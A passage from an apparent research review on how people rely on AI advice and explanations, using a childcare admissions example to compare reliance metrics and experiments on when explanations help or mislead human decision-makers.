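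Their framework compares the officer with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the file and both answers and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. If each correct file counts as one unit of payoff, the example gives these reference points:

- The baseline is the better result of always following the officer's first answers or always following the software, which is 80.
- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker achieves. It is at most 94, because on six files neither party has the right answer.
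- A constrained benchmark shows how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to switch exactly as often as the real officer.

The reliance loss is the difference between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it results from switching too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the difference between the constrained benchmark and the officer's actual score, and it results from switching on the wrong files.

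Without the explanation, the officer switches 16 times. If all 16 switches had been to correct advice, she would have had 86 correct files (56 + 16 + 14). With the explanation, she switches 27 times. At best, 24 of those switches would have been helpful and 3 harmful, giving her 91 correct files (56 + 24 + 11).

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with the same number of switches | 86 | 91 |
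| Reliance loss | 94 − 86 = 8 | 94 − 91 = 3 |
| Actual result | 78 | 79 |
| Discrimination loss | 86 − 78 = 8 | 91 − 79 = 12 |

(Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 14 files, so that they can compare different tasks.)

The ideal number of switches is 24. Guo and colleagues use "under-reliance" and "over-reliance" to describe the overall level of acceptance. In this sense, the officer under-relies without the explanation and over-relies with it, but her over-reliance accounts for only three files. The larger problem is that she accepts the wrong recommendations. An authority that saw these figures should spend its money on helping officers find the files on which the software is wrong, rather than on teaching them to trust it less.

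Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. The participants accepted more advice than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, the software was so much better than the participants that always following its advice would have beaten the average result in every group. Such an experiment can hardly show that people and software do better together than the software does alone, whatever explanations people receive.

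The figure of 94 is what Guo and colleagues call an upper bound, because it assumes that every file contains a clue to whether the officer or the recommendation is right. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and work out which of the two is right more often in each group. If the files contained no clues at all, the best policy would be to accept every recommendation. Even the ten right answers that the officer kept without the explanation would have been more likely to be wrong, given what the officer could know. Clues are more likely to be missing for estimates of a child's need for support than for certificates.

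The framework also implies that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because it contains no information beyond the file and the advice. She would have noticed the outdated employment certificate without a rule trace. Real officers have limited time and attention, so an explanation can still help them, but only by making the information they already have easier to use.

The ideal decision-maker can only choose between the officer's first answer and the software's, and RAIR and RSR ignore the cases where these agree. An experiment that reports only RAIR and RSR would therefore miss one kind of help that an explanation could give in childcare admissions. An officer might read in a rule trace that the software used an old certificate, realise that she used the same one, and correct an error that both had made. In the example, she could do this on up to six files.

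### What 22 experiments measured

Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 experiments from 729 search results. Sixteen of the experiments reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), 9 reported relative self-reliance (RSR) and 8 reported under-reliance.

Over-reliance can be calculated in different ways, so anyone comparing two papers needs to check the denominators first. In the example without an explanation, the officer ends up with the software's wrong answer on 10 of the 20 files where the advice is wrong, which could be reported as 50% over-reliance. But she had already made six of those mistakes before she saw the advice. She was right at first on the other 14 files and switched to the wrong answer on four of them, which gives 29%. The formula in the appendix to the review divides the same four files by all 38 disagreements and gives 11%.

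Two of the experiments used another approach, developed by Federico Cabitza and colleagues. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give the formula for its measure of automation bias, which divides the odds of a harmful switch by the odds that the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice. Both odds refer to all 100 files:

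without explanation: (4 ÷ 96) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 0.38

with explanation: (9 ÷ 91) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 1.88

A value above 1 means that wrong advice changes more right answers than it leaves unchanged. The measure makes the harm in the example clear, but it doesn't count the six additional corrections, which have a separate ratio.

The participants are a bigger problem than the formulas. The novices in 20 of the 22 studies were lay users or crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, and 45% of the studies set tasks that did not match the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants a base fee plus 12 cents for each correct answer. That is a reasonable incentive for judging hotel reviews, but it poorly reproduces the pressures of a caseload and of parents who may appeal.

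Expertise can even reverse the overall effect of an explanation. Suppose an experienced officer is right on 95 of the 100 files without help, while the software is still right on 80. She is then right and the software wrong on 19 files, and the reverse is true on 4. If the explanation changed her RAIR and RSR by the same amounts as in the example, she would correct one more mistake but give up almost seven more right answers. An authority therefore can't use RAIR and RSR from a study of novices to determine whether the same explanation would help its staff, even if the staff reacted to it in the same way.

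Participants in experiments also see far more wrong advice than most offices would tolerate. Schemmer and colleagues used software that was right on 86% of reviews, but they selected the reviews they showed so that it was right on only half. They needed the wrong advice to calculate RSR. But if admissions software were wrong on two files in a hundred, an officer might see only correct advice for days, and she would probably check it less and less. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

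The two-step procedure may itself change behaviour. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, and found that participants who answered before seeing the advice relied on it more appropriately than those who saw it from the start. Two-step experiments may therefore overstate how appropriately staff would rely on advice in an office where the recommendation appears as soon as the file opens.

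### What the measures miss when places are scarce

To calculate RAIR and RSR, someone must decide which answer was right. For a hardship letter, the "right" answer may be only the reviewer's opinion. If a panel reviewed the nine harmful switches in the example again and decided that four of the letters did meet the rule, the officer's RSR would rise from 36% to 50% and her RAIR from 75% to 79%, although she had done nothing differently. An authority could at least report how much the figures change when different reviewers decide which answers are right.

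Sometimes a reviewer cannot settle a disagreement because it is about values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses personal and moral questions that may have no single correct answer to study which AI advisors people choose when the advisors' decisions and reasons match their own values to different degrees. A similar study could test whether officers follow advice that fits their own idea of need. It would describe their reliance but would not show whether it was appropriate.

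The measures also treat all errors as equally serious. In the example, the explanation led to six more corrections and five more harmful switches. If a harmful switch does w times as much damage as a missed correction, the net benefit is

6 − 5w

which is positive only if w is below 1.2. An authority that thought it even a quarter worse to be led into a new error than to leave an old one standing should therefore reject the explanation, despite the higher accuracy. Guo and colleagues' framework can accommodate such weights because it scores decisions by payoff, but someone has to choose the payoffs. In admissions this is especially hard, because the harm from a wrong score depends on the other applications.

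Schemmer and colleagues define their measures from a "single task instance perspective", which treats each case separately. A harmful switch on Cem's file therefore counts as one error, and Ben's file still counts as a correct decision. Adding up errors across files can also overstate the damage. If the software wrongly recommended 3 points for every family that sent a letter, and the officer accepted them all, RSR would be very low, but those families would stay in the same order, and the families that lost out would be those that had sent no letter.

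An experiment with a realistic set of applications could directly measure how officers' scoring errors affect children's placements. The researchers would run the matching once with the officers' final scores and once with the correct scores, and count the children whose placement differed. They could then compare that number between officers who saw an explanation and officers who did not.

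## Why explanations can make people accept wrong advice

An explanation can help an officer catch a mistake only if she compares it with the file, and people often don't. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites several experiments in which people who received wrong advice made worse decisions on average than they would have made alone, even when the advice came with an explanation. The paper suggests a reason from dual-process theory, the idea in psychology that people mostly think quickly, using shortcuts, and only sometimes slowly and with effort. An officer can use an explanation to check the advice carefully, but she can also take the shortcut of trusting the advice because it has an explanation.

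The shortcut could work in several ways. She may take the explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or feel that the decision now belongs partly to the system. She may accept the advice after barely reading the explanation, or read it and be persuaded because it is well written.

### The explanation as a sign of competence

In the 2026 experiment *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 online participants a price classification task with AI advice. Some participants also saw feature attributions. The researchers counted harmful switches (to wrong advice) and helpful switches (to correct advice).

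They found two opposed effects on harmful switches. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches. But it also went with more trust in the system's competence and a greater tendency to hold the system responsible, and these were associated with more harmful switches. Statisticians call this competitive mediation, because the direct effect and the indirect effects pull in different directions:

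total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility

As an invented example, suppose transparency directly prevents 4 harmful switches in 100 cases but adds 3 through trust and 2 through responsibility. The net result is one more harmful switch, which a simple comparison of people with and without explanations could easily miss. A study might therefore find "no effect" when there are two fairly large effects that nearly cancel out.

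In Matschak and colleagues' data, the additional trust made people more likely to follow wrong advice but didn't noticeably help them correct their own mistakes.

The researchers could randomly assign the explanations but not how much participants trusted the software. A participant who dislikes effort might both trust the software more and switch to its advice more readily. The statistics would then suggest that explanations affected switching by changing trust, even if they didn't. I think the experiment is good evidence that explanations can have mixed effects, but weaker evidence about how those effects arise.

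Some trust in advice because it comes with reasons is reasonable, since a colleague who can explain her advice is often a better guide than one who can't. But software of this kind attaches an explanation to every recommendation, right or wrong, so the presence of an explanation doesn't indicate whether the recommendation for a particular file is right. Even explanations without useful content can raise trust, according to earlier work by Eiband and colleagues that Mishra and colleagues cite.

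In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, agreement between two assessments acted as a similar cue. The 240 participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but not professionally. Each judged whether 16 listings were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. When the separate assessments of the photos and the technical details agreed, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

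Participants seem to have treated this uninformative agreement as confirmation. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. (The wrong advice in each group came from only eight listings, so the exact percentages could easily differ with other cars.) Admissions software could give the same impression of confirmation if it read a family's employment certificate and hardship letter separately and reported that both indicated high need.

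### Responsibility for the decision

An officer may doubt a recommendation and still accept it because she feels that any mistake would be the system's rather than hers. Matschak and colleagues argue that people increasingly see AI as able to act and carry responsibility, and that they have little reason to check advice carefully when a single decision has few consequences for them.

An explanation could make it easier to hand over responsibility because it gives the officer a reason she can copy into the file and point to if the parents complain. Without an explanation, she would have to write her own justification, and in doing so might notice that the evidence was weak. This is a plausible extension of the experiment to office work, but the experiment did not involve officials, files or complaints.

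The effect could be stronger or weaker in admissions. An officer has a professional duty to the families, and her name may be on the decision, which should make her more careful than someone classifying prices online. But the same pressure might make her value an explanation as protection against blame. The parents of a displaced child like Ben also have no obvious way to trace their loss to her decision.

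### Explanations that people barely read

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes the experiment on students at risk of dropping out, which began as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust. The researchers were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations, which was less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases. The analysis covers 283 people: 72 saw the advice alone, 74 saw the influential facts highlighted in the student's data, 74 read the same information as text, and 63 saw it as a bar chart.

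The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, asking participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those shown this test, 87% failed it. The researchers first took this to mean that almost nobody had worked seriously, but later decided that they had designed the test badly. It came in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already given the right answer and the software had agreed, so participants had little reason to read the explanation.

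Participants were selective about where they spent their time. They took about four times as long to give their final answer with a text explanation as with advice alone, three times as long with a bar chart, and almost twice as long with highlighting. They took a little over half as long when the software agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes an officer less likely to read the explanation closely when she and the software have made the same mistake, such as using the same outdated certificate.

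Participants also lost little accuracy by skimming. Their answers were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the advice and 72.3% afterwards, while the software was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%. Someone who accepted every suggestion without examining it would have done about as well. Final answers given in under two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than those that took more than 20 seconds (66.8%), probably because people spent longer on difficult cases.

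Inattention can account for why explanations often fail to help, but it can't by itself account for why they make people more likely to accept advice. People have to be responding to something about the explanation, even if it is only its presence.

### Prose that persuades

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) made their explanations harder to skip by showing the text word by word and letting participants answer only when it was complete. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a secondary school student would pass a course. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied the predictions and explanations.

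For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also read an explanation the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each answer whether it was right.

The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. How often people followed the prediction did differ significantly, although the version they saw accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The narratives made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts might also have made people slower and worse at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones, but this needs a separate test.

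It may seem odd that people could follow the software more often without becoming more accurate, since it was right on roughly 70% of cases. But the expected gain is small. If people followed both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points:

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2

An experiment of this size could easily miss a change that small, so the finding on accuracy doesn't establish that narratives are harmless or useless.

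People can also find a narrative convincing without acting on it. Marusich and colleagues describe work by Martens and colleagues, who used language models to turn feature attributions and counterfactual explanations into stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for attributions and 90% for counterfactuals. The stories based on attributions also tended to improve readers' understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the AI.

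### The MIT Solve experiment

The experiment closest to a real allocation decision took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding for each. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, recruited 228 people to screen 48 real submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners decided whether each submission should go on to the next stage. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and, when it recommended failing one, named the criteria the submission didn't meet.

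The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations alone, and recommendations with a written rationale. Some criteria were objective, meaning screeners could check them against facts, and others called for personal judgement. In childcare admissions, checking an employment certificate is like the first kind, and assessing a hardship letter is like the second.

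Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale, than when they had none. The rationale did not change how often they followed the advice on the objective criteria, but on the subjective criteria they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. These effects were similar for the 72 experts, who were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, and for the 156 community screeners.

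*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the working paper, presented the additional rejections as a sign of rigour. But stricter decisions are better only if the rejected submissions deserved to be rejected. The researchers used an expert panel's judgement as the standard for this.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but adding rationales increased compliance without further improving decision quality. The researchers attributed this additional compliance to how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were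 across criteria. Similarly, participants in the used-car experiment took agreement between two assessments as confirmation.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a more negative result from the newest version of the study. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with narratives did not. The narratives made screeners particularly likely to follow advice to reject and "substantially" increased the number of submissions they rejected that the panel would have advanced. The narratives also reduced how often screeners recognised and overrode wrong advice.

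The versions differ on whether advice with a narrative was better than no advice. They all report that adding the narrative made people more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions. The comparison between advice with and without a narrative is the one that matters for an authority deciding whether to add explanations to its software.

The narratives probably increased compliance with only some recommendations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newest version, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time both with and without narratives, compared with 54% among screeners who saw no advice. If these second-hand figures are right, the recommendations themselves caused most of the rise in agreement, and the narratives mattered mainly by changing which recommendations people accepted.

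The experiment had 228 participants, considerably fewer than the roughly 400 planned in its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials in economics. Their 3,002 decisions concern only 48 submissions, so a few unusual proposals or badly written rationales could affect the results a good deal. Which rejections count as "wrong" also depends on the panel.

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. Screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. Reading the rationale may have given them something to check, or people who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more in search of support. Either way, the rationales seem less harmful when screeners could compare them with facts.

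For childcare, this suggests that narrative advice on hardship letters deserves more caution than narrative advice on working hours. The direction of the error also matters, because wrongly refusing hardship points may harm the family that wrote the letter, and wrongly awarding them may harm another family.

### Which results show harm

An increase in acceptance is harmful only to the extent that people accept more wrong advice. The results differ on this point.

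| Comparison | Right advice | Wrong advice | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Solve, narratives added to recommendations | More compliance overall, mainly with rejections | More wrong rejections | No improvement |
| MIT Solve, objective criteria only | No difference in compliance | No difference in compliance | Not reported separately |
| Income and school results, narratives | Followed more | Followed more | No significant change |
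| Used cars, separate assessments shown | Followed more (69.8% to 74.7%) | Overridden less (41.9% to 35.8%) | No significant change |
| Used cars, explanations | Followed more (69.9% to 74.6%) | No significant change in overrides (40.0% to 37.7%) | Small improvement |
| Price classification, feature attributions | No comparable effects | Opposed effects | Depends on which effect is larger |

The newest MIT Solve results show harmful acceptance most clearly, because the narratives led to more wrong rejections without any overall improvement. In the experiment with persuasive narratives and in the separate car assessments, people accepted more advice in general, including wrong advice. The written explanations in the car experiment had the most favourable results, since they increased acceptance of correct advice and the small fall in correct overrides could be due to chance.

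Even there, Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. When participants saw no explanation, they accepted about six in ten wrong recommendations. Some of them would presumably have made the same mistake alone, but the researchers didn't record what participants thought before they saw the advice.

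These figures allow a rough calculation of when an explanation is worth having. If the software is right on a share p of the files, adding the explanation changes the share of correct decisions, in percentage points, by

4.7p − 2.3(1 − p)

In the experiment, p was 0.75 and the gain was 2.9 points. On these estimates, the explanation would raise accuracy if the software was right on more than a third of the files. The separate assessments reduced correct overrides by 6.1 points and increased acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points, so they would raise accuracy only if the software was right on more than about 55% of files. If accepting wrong advice is twice as harmful as rejecting right advice, the thresholds rise to about 49% for the explanation and 71% for the separate assessments.

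(The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to software with a different error rate, which they might not. It also takes the 2.3 points at face value, although the true change could be zero or considerably larger.)

Most authorities would expect their software to clear these thresholds, so they have little reason to remove explanations of this kind if their goal is average accuracy. But an authority that relies on officers to catch the software's mistakes needs explanations that help them do so. In the car experiment, explanations made participants agree more often with software that was usually right, but participants caught no more of its errors.

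### The effect of long series of similar tasks

The over-reliance in these experiments may come simply from repetition. Someone judging a fifteenth used car for a fixed payment may be tired or bored and accept whatever the software recommends. Matschak and colleagues themselves argue that repeated, similar decisions encourage people to save effort.

Repetition alone can't explain the difference that explanations make, because the comparison groups did the same kind of task without explanations. Repetition could still make explanations more harmful than in a single decision if people read the first few carefully and later stop paying attention to their content. Researchers could test this by giving some people one file and others a long series, with and without explanations in each case, and comparing how often they follow wrong advice.

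The existing experiments test this only indirectly. Participants judged fairly short series of 15 students, 16 cars, or 20 people's incomes or school results. At MIT Solve, screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each, on real proposals that differed from one another far more than rows of data do. Narratives increased compliance there too, so the effect does not seem to require a long run of near-identical tasks.

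Feedback doesn't seem to remove this effect either. Participants in the experiment with persuasive narratives learned after every case whether they had been right, and the narratives still increased their reliance on wrong predictions. An admissions officer rarely gets such feedback. If she wrongly accepts 3 points for Cem, she will probably never find out, and she may have several hundred more files to review before the matching.

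## What helps people catch wrong advice

An officer who checks a recommendation spends time on it whether or not she finds a mistake. The check is worth her while only if

chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > effort of checking

Suppose the software is wrong on one file in five, a check finds 60% of the errors, and the officer considers a missed error as bad as 50 minutes of lost work. A check is then worth

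0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6 minutes

so a check that takes 10 minutes doesn't pay and one that takes 4 minutes does. An explanation can help by making the check shorter or the errors easier to find. It can also do the reverse of what the authority intended. If a fluent explanation persuades the officer that the software is wrong on only one file in ten, the check seems to be worth 3 minutes, and she skips even the short one.

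Admissions software would probably be wrong much less often than this. With two errors in a hundred files, the same check is worth 36 seconds of the officer's time. But that figure counts only her own trouble, and most of the loss falls on a child like Ben. If a nursery place is worth 50 hours to his family, including their loss makes the check worth 36 minutes (0.02 × 0.6 × 3,000 minutes). The authority should then want the 10-minute check, but an officer who considers only her own trouble won't make it.

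### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, applied this way of thinking from behavioural economics to explained advice. They suspected that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking the reasons for an answer about a text means reading the text. They chose mazes for their experiments so that they could make checking easier or harder.

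Across five experiments, 731 online participants saw mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI, usually right 80% of the time, told them which exit to choose. The basic explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. This fits the model, because checking the path saves a lot of work in a large maze but is only slightly quicker than solving a small one. But the researchers had expected an improvement in the medium-sized mazes too, so the saving apparently has to be large before people change their behaviour.

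Some participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. Another version coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong recommendations each, and none of them accepted any wrong advice.

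People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to read or the mazes were difficult.

This is good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward and isn't simply a fixed human weakness. But a maze is close to an ideal case for checking, because an unbroken path to an exit proves that the answer is right, and every mistake was visible on the screen. The researchers also avoided features known to raise trust, such as a humanlike AI. This may be why the laborious written directions did no harm, while the written rationales at MIT Solve made screeners accept more advice. The effort of checking can account for explanations that fail to help, but explanations that make matters worse must have some further effect, such as giving the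 impression that errors are rare.

### Certificates and need scores

In childcare admissions, the closest equivalent to a highlighted path is a rule trace. If it shows "142 hours, 200 points" and links to the employment certificate, the officer can compare the numbers in perhaps 15 seconds. By the calculation above, this check is worth doing even if the software is wrong on only two files in a hundred. Without the link, she might need several minutes to find the certificate, and the check would no longer be worth doing.

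The link helps only with errors that the linked page reveals. If a parent has sent a newer certificate and the software used the old one, the officer will open the old one, see that the hours match, and move on. The software could make this error almost as easy to find as one that the linked page reveals by listing every document in the folder that mentions working hours, with its date.

An admissions officer can confirm the facts behind a predicted need score without learning whether the score is right. She has almost no chance of finding an error, so checking is almost no use to her, no matter how short the explanation is or how often her manager reminds her to be careful.

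To catch a wrong estimate, an officer needs information that the software didn't have, such as the impressions of staff who met the child. The authority can also compare past estimates with the support that children turned out to need. This would show whether the estimates are generally accurate, which an officer can't tell from one file.

### Sources and contradictions in language-model answers

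Language models often answer questions without giving the reader anything to check. In the experiments reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding sources to answers reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this and other studies of how people deal with AI errors in practical tasks. They report that people also relied less on wrong answers when those answers contained contradictions they could notice, and they think sources and contradictions both help by making answers easier to check. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make readers feel the matter is settled without helping them test it.

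It isn't clear how much checking people did. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the experiments on sources opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents, which is plausible, since they had selected good sources. But if a quarter of readers open a source and some of them find the error, average reliance on wrong answers will fall even if nobody else changes their mind.

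Contradictions arise partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question. An authority could use this by running the software twice on each hardship letter and showing the officer where the results differ. This would take little effort and give her a reason to read those letters closely. Matching results would be little evidence that the advice is correct, as with the matching assessments in the used-car experiment.

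### Documents beside the advice

Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. Their 208 online participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labeled each claim true or false and gave a certainty level, and participants could click to open the two documents behind its verdict. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Two groups also read an explanation, either of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty.

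Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure, but participants who received them were less likely to open every document (55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations, compared with 83% in the group without).

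This drop in reading did no measurable harm in the experiment, and some participants said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot faulty reasoning. Reading less might do harm in an office if officers read a summary of a hardship letter instead of the letter itself.

The experiment also made checking unusually attractive. Half of the verdicts were wrong, which would raise the value of a check in the officer's calculation from 6 minutes to 15. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do any. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse people would have done without them. Still, participants opened these documents much more often than people clicked on links in the earlier experiments, so authorities should probably put the certificate right next to the advice.

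(Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources to prevent participants from judging the evidence by its origin. Some then looked for other signs of quality, and treated statistics as a mark of credibility. An officer could make the same mistake with a letter full of precise figures.)

### Knowing which fact to question

Counterfactual explanations might help an officer who can't check everything decide where to start. In the Bunkyo example, one would lead her straight to the second parent's employment certificate, provided she already had some idea of the cutoff.

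In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 participants, most of whom knew little about lending, each accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some had AI advice alone, and the rest had advice with similar past cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactual explanations. Feature attributions had no significant advantage in accuracy, although the researchers had expected them to produce the most accurate decisions.

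Analyses that they ran afterwards favoured the counterfactual explanations, even though participants found these harder to understand than feature attributions. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow right advice. Their figures may support a more interesting reading. On the logarithmic scale of their statistical model, counterfactuals had an effect of 0.87 on accuracy, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the advice was right. If the 0.87 refers to wrong advice, as it would in the usual set-up of such a model, the effect when the advice was right is

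0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03

or practically nothing. Counterfactuals would then have more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the advice was wrong, and left decisions alone when it was right. A safeguard should do exactly this. But the result is one of many unplanned comparisons, with about 48 people in each group and three wrong recommendations per person, so it is a reason to run another experiment and not yet a reason to buy software.

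What the reader knows also affects whether an explanation exposes an error. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified short biographies with AI advice. Some overrode the advice because they already had a strong opinion about the answer. Others thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong facts, or recognised the kind of case that an AI tends to get wrong.

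Feature attributions did not improve these participants' decisions and made them accept more wrong advice. Participants did better when they saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. With these examples, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Anyone can recognize an AI's mistake about a similar person as a warning, without knowing how the model works. The examples also interfered less with participants' own thinking.

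Most of these participants had experience with machine learning, and talking aloud may have made them think harder than usual. Chen and colleagues also mention an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature attributions worked better than examples. The conclusion that relevant knowledge helps people catch wrong advice therefore seems safer than the ranking of explanations. For example, an officer who knows that a local factory states working hours per fortnight will notice an odd monthly total that a newcomer would accept.

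Explanations can also affect how well people judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of flats, and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI whose answer they didn't see. A randomly chosen group first learned how the AI generally weighed the facts. This group judged their own ability more accurately than the others, left more cases to the AI, and chose those cases better. The effect occurred mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own. That difference made overconfident people less sure of themselves.

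Such self-knowledge would help an officer decide when to ask for help, but it might not help her catch wrong advice. In a small experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen, Feng and colleagues found that people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch to a conflicting answer from the AI (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026). Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. An officer who loses confidence will therefore give up more of her wrong answers, but also more of her right ones, unless her doubts are mostly about the files she got wrong.

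### Stated uncertainty and warnings

Software can also show how certain each recommendation is. Suppose its recommendations are again wrong for 20 of 100 files, and it marks 30 files as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 with wrong recommendations. Checking one of these 30 files is worth 15 minutes to the officer (0.5 × 0.6 × 50), while checking one of the other 70, which include only five errors, is worth about 2 minutes. Since a check takes 10 minutes, it is worthwhile only for the uncertain files.

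People do respond to stated confidence. In the loan experiment, high stated confidence more than tripled the odds that participants followed the advice, and they reported less mental effort. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Stated confidence is useful only if it is lower when the advice is more likely to be wrong. A program may correctly read 124 hours on a certificate, with almost complete confidence, although the certificate is out of date.

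Cohen and colleagues compared stated probabilities with explanations in two further experiments. In one, participants had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and in the other, they answered logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Each group had 20 people. The advice was right on six of ten questions. The middle column of figures shows how often participants rejected a wrong answer and also found the right one.

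| Task and support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, language-model explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Shapes, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Law test, advice alone | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Law test, language-model explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Law test, expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Law test, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

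In the shapes task, the probabilities seemed to help people correct errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the law test, people given language-model explanations did best by a wide margin, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still corrected fewer than half of its errors.

The effort needed to check an explanation may account for the contrast. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question, but has to translate a verbal description of shapes back into the picture, as with the written directions in the mazes. Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether people checked anything, so this remains a guess. The comparison with shapes is also flawed because the explanations and the probabilities came from different models, which may have made different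 kinds of errors. The paper also gives the same test statistic for error correction and for accuracy on the law test, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have risen from 61% to 70% if the software had decided the puzzles on which its first choice was clearly ahead of its second, and people had decided the rest. An authority could divide its files in the same way and save its officers a lot of time, but any mistake the software made on its share would then go into the matching without an officer seeing it.

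General warnings seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, people caught more errors when they read a description of where the AI tended to fail. This may be because checking takes effort. A warning that any file might be wrong gives an admissions officer no reason to check one file more carefully than another. If she knows that the software often misreads handwritten certificates, she can recognise the few files that have them at a glance and check those more carefully.

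### Making people think first

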